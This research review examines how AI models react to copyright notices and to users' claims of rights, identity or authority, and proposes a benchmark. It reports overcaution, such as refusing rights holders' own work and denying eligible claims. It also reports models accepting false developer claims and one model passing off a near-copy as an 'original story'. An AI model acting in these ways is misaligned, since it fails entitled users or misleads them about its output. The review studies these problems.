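Notices had a clearer effect here than in 2024, but only on some models. Placing the original notice in the text raised Claude 3.7's average refusal rate from 7% to 28% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 73%. Placing the same notice inside the image raised Claude's rate to 20% and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Gemini 2.0's average refusal rate never exceeded 4%, and the eight models with downloadable weights all stayed below 10%.

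As a remedy, Xu, Zhang and colleagues built a system called CopyGuard, which checks the text in the image for a copyright notice. If there is none, it searches the web for the source and uses another model to check whether the work is still protected. It also assesses whether the request is risky. When the work seems protected and the request seems risky, CopyGuard gives the model a warning and suggests a safer task, such as a summary. With CopyGuard, average refusal rates for excerpts without a notice rose from 1% to 62% for Gemini 2.0 and from 7% to 64% for Claude 3.7.

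The evidence that CopyGuard doesn't refuse too much is weaker. The researchers tested 80 requests about unprotected content and 80 harmless requests about protected content, such as requests for summaries, and found no refusals. But they report these results for only one model, LLaVA-1.5, which hadn't refused any of the requests without CopyGuard either. Zero refusals in 80 attempts is also compatible with a true refusal rate of nearly 4%.

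Neither study included a user who held the rights. Suppose a songwriter photographs her own lyric sheet, which has a copyright line with her name on it, and asks for a French translation. CopyGuard treats any notice as proof of protection, and its instructions give translation into French as an example of an infringing request. It would warn the model against translating her own song, because none of its steps depends on who the user is.

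### "Don't worry about licenses"

In *Copyright-Bench* (2026), Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt tested a statement closer to a rights claim. They asked AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) to choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or cap, or an investor presentation. Half of the 200 pictures were public-domain images from the US National Park Service. The others were similar-looking pictures from a commercial agency, with a copyright notice in each file's metadata. An agent could always complete the task with a public-domain picture.

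The user was in a hurry in two versions of the task, and in one of them also told the agent not to worry about licences. On the website task, adding this remark cut Claude Opus 4.5's use of protected pictures from 40% to 20% but raised Llama 4 Scout's from 53% to 65%. All seven proprietary models became more careful, while all four models with downloadable weights became less careful, as did the people who did the same tasks for comparison.

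Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licences, even a dismissive one, may lead the proprietary models to check them. If so, an honest user who brings up copyright could get less help than one who never mentions it. But "don't worry about licenses" could come from someone who doesn't care about the law or from someone whose company subscribes to the picture agency. The models' caution also did the user no harm because a free picture was available, whereas a songwriter who wants her own lyrics can't use somebody else's instead.

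The researchers also read the records of 100 cases in which an agent chose a protected picture. In about 45%, the agent never opened the metadata. In some others, it saw the notice but reasoned that the user must have secured the rights because the picture was already in the project folder. This closely resembles OpenAI's presumption about supplied content, except that the agents applied it to pictures for commercial use.

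### Claims of authority and identity

Models may refuse more often when users say they have permission, even if the claim is true. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the students had permission for this work. The models, from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned this permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest.

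The students may have mentioned permission mainly when a request sounded dangerous. To check this, Campbell and colleagues used a model to remove the mentions and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the mention itself caused some refusals, perhaps because attackers often claim permission too. However, the researchers describe rewriting requests that models had already refused, so part of the drop could come from asking again. Their software also overcounted refusals, labeling 50% of a sample of 200 answers as refusals, while human reviewers labeled 35%.

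In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) studied how models respond to users who falsely claim to have helped develop them. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 all rejected the bare claim, but Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted it later in the conversation without outside proof. Qwen and Mistral then said that this identity gave the user no new access or permissions. Llama still refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets, but it claimed to see details of its own internal state, some of which didn't match the computer it was running on. Abbas and Xu report only one outcome for each model, so their results don't show how often these responses occur.

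Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that models that check other AI systems' actions often approve risky actions more readily when a claim of authorization has lost its "unverified" label.

The most careful of these experiments, reported in *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested models that approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each of the 130 requests lacked one required item, such as a receipt, so the written rules clearly required a denial. The basic test changed only the customer's note, which was labeled unverified. When the models answered without extended reasoning, a note asserting the missing fact raised wrong approvals by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that added no new facts raised them by at most 3 points. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of these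 requests in any test.

Yao and colleagues found that the same assertion often had more effect as a separate message than as part of the original request. The difference was 5 to 43 points in six of the seven combinations of model and reasoning setting they compared. This matters for rights claims because a songwriter may not think to say "I wrote it" until the assistant has refused her.

Yao and colleagues also told the models to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified. Wrong approvals fell for most models, but some eligible customers were denied. When the company's records confirmed the missing item, the instruction lowered the approval rate of Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended reasoning from 86% to 77%. A rule against believing users can therefore lead a model to reject claims that other evidence supports.

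A stated purpose may matter less than a stated fact. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that changed one feature of a request at a time and measured how eight models responded. When the stated goal changed from misleading other people to improving a document, refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41%. But this comparison used only 13 prompts, and the margin of error ranges from a drop of about ten percentage points to a rise of about six.

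### How far these results apply to copyright

The reassuring result of the developer study is the one least likely to apply to claims of authorship. Qwen and Mistral could accept that the user was a developer without disclosing anything, because being a developer gave the user no extra access. But an assistant that accepts "I wrote it" has accepted the fact that may make it lawful to recite the song. A company can also keep passwords and private files where the model can't access them, so that a mistake about identity exposes nothing. It can't easily do this with lyrics the model has already learned.

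The competition results may not carry over to pasted drafts. A request about breaking into computers sounds dangerous even before the user claims to have permission, and the claim may make it seem more suspicious. Saying "this is mine" may have no effect on a request to proofread a poem, because proofreading doesn't sound dangerous. Requests to recite lyrics from memory are more like the security requests, because models have learned to refuse many of them.

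The approval models had written rules and a label instructing them not to rely on the customer's note. An assistant that follows OpenAI's presumption instead starts by trusting the user when the user supplies text, while Claude Fable 5.1 is instructed to disregard the user's word about dates when handling lyrics. Two companies' assistants could therefore respond differently to the same claim even if the underlying models were equally inclined to accept it.

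Claims about the public domain raise a separate problem because they may contradict facts the model has learned. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) concludes that models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively", and cites earlier studies in which a user's certainty or apparent authority made models more agreeable. A model may therefore push back too little when a music teacher confidently says that a song from 1935 is out of copyright, even if it has the correct date.

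### A test that changes only the claim

No published test appears to change only a user's claim about copyright while keeping the rest of the request the same. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) reviews the existing benchmarks. Some measure how much protected text or image content a model reproduces, and others count refusals of requests that raise copyright concerns. Liu et al. and Mueller et al. compared requests for protected and public-domain books, but did not test requests in which the user claims to have the rights.

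The missing test would put the same request to a model in several versions.

| Version | What the user adds | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | A neutral sentence | How often the model helps anyway |
| Copyright mentioned | A remark about copyright that claims nothing | Whether the subject alone makes the model cautious |
| Vague claim | "I have the rights" | Whether a bare assertion changes the answer |
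| Detailed claim | Who gave permission, when and for what use | Whether details matter, although a liar can invent them |
| Valid document | A licence that covers the request | Whether good evidence helps an entitled user |
| Flawed document | An expired licence, or one for another song | Whether the model reads what it receives |

The neutral sentence ensures that any effect comes from the claim and not from a longer message. Yao and colleagues used one for the same purpose. The remark about copyright would test Hui and colleagues' explanation for the proprietary models' caution.

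Researchers would need three kinds of text: copyrighted songs, old poems in the public domain, and unpublished drafts. They could recruit working songwriters who still own their songs, so that "I have the rights" is true when the songwriter sends it and false when a researcher does. They could pay writers for new drafts that no model has seen. Models would be asked to edit pasted text of all three kinds, and also to recite the songs and poems from memory when given only the title.

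*CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of defences against copying, uses five public-domain novels instead of protected books so that other researchers can share the material and repeat the test. Public-domain novels wouldn't work here, because a model may have learned that they are free to use, in which case the user's claim shouldn't affect its answer. The researchers could publish the titles, requests and scores without the protected lyrics.

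Scoring needs care when honest users and liars send the same words. Suppose a model recites a protected song in 30% of the conversations that contain the same vague claim. It then wrongly helps 30% of the impostors and wrongly refuses 70% of the real owners. The two error rates will add up to 100% however often the model recites the song. Whether it should do so more or less often depends on the harm of each error and on how much more likely a real owner is than an impostor to make that claim. A laboratory test can't measure this likelihood ratio.

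When users attach documents, a model can reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful help by checking them. If it helps 80% of users who attach a valid licence and 10% of those who attach a flawed one, it wrongly refuses 20% of the first group and wrongly helps 10% of the second. If it helps 80% of both groups, it is probably reacting to the attachment without checking what the licence covers. This part of the test would also have to include convincing forgeries.

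Testing models with public-domain texts would show whether they can distinguish a false claim from an unlawful use. A user who says he wrote Keats's "To Autumn" is lying or joking, but anyone may use the poem. The assistant should recite it and might mention that Keats wrote it. A refusal would be based on the user's honesty rather than his right to the text.

The researchers should also try each claim both in the opening message and as a reply to a refusal, given what Yao and colleagues found about separate messages. They should test the companies' own apps as well as the models without a system prompt. Otherwise the results for Claude, for example, might not include the effect of Anthropic's instructions about lyrics.

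Refusals alone would be a poor measure of the outcome. One model in the 2024 study of notices refused to repeat a passage on copyright grounds, then generated an "original story" that closely matched it. A better score would record how much of the text the user received and whether the assistant did what the user asked, and would count a summary or two quoted lines as partial help.

The test would take 4,500 conversations per model, with six versions of the request, five combinations of text and task, 50 texts for each combination and three repetitions. Trying the claims again after a refusal would add to that, but the test would still be feasible, since Yao and colleagues made more than 60,000 model calls for their study.
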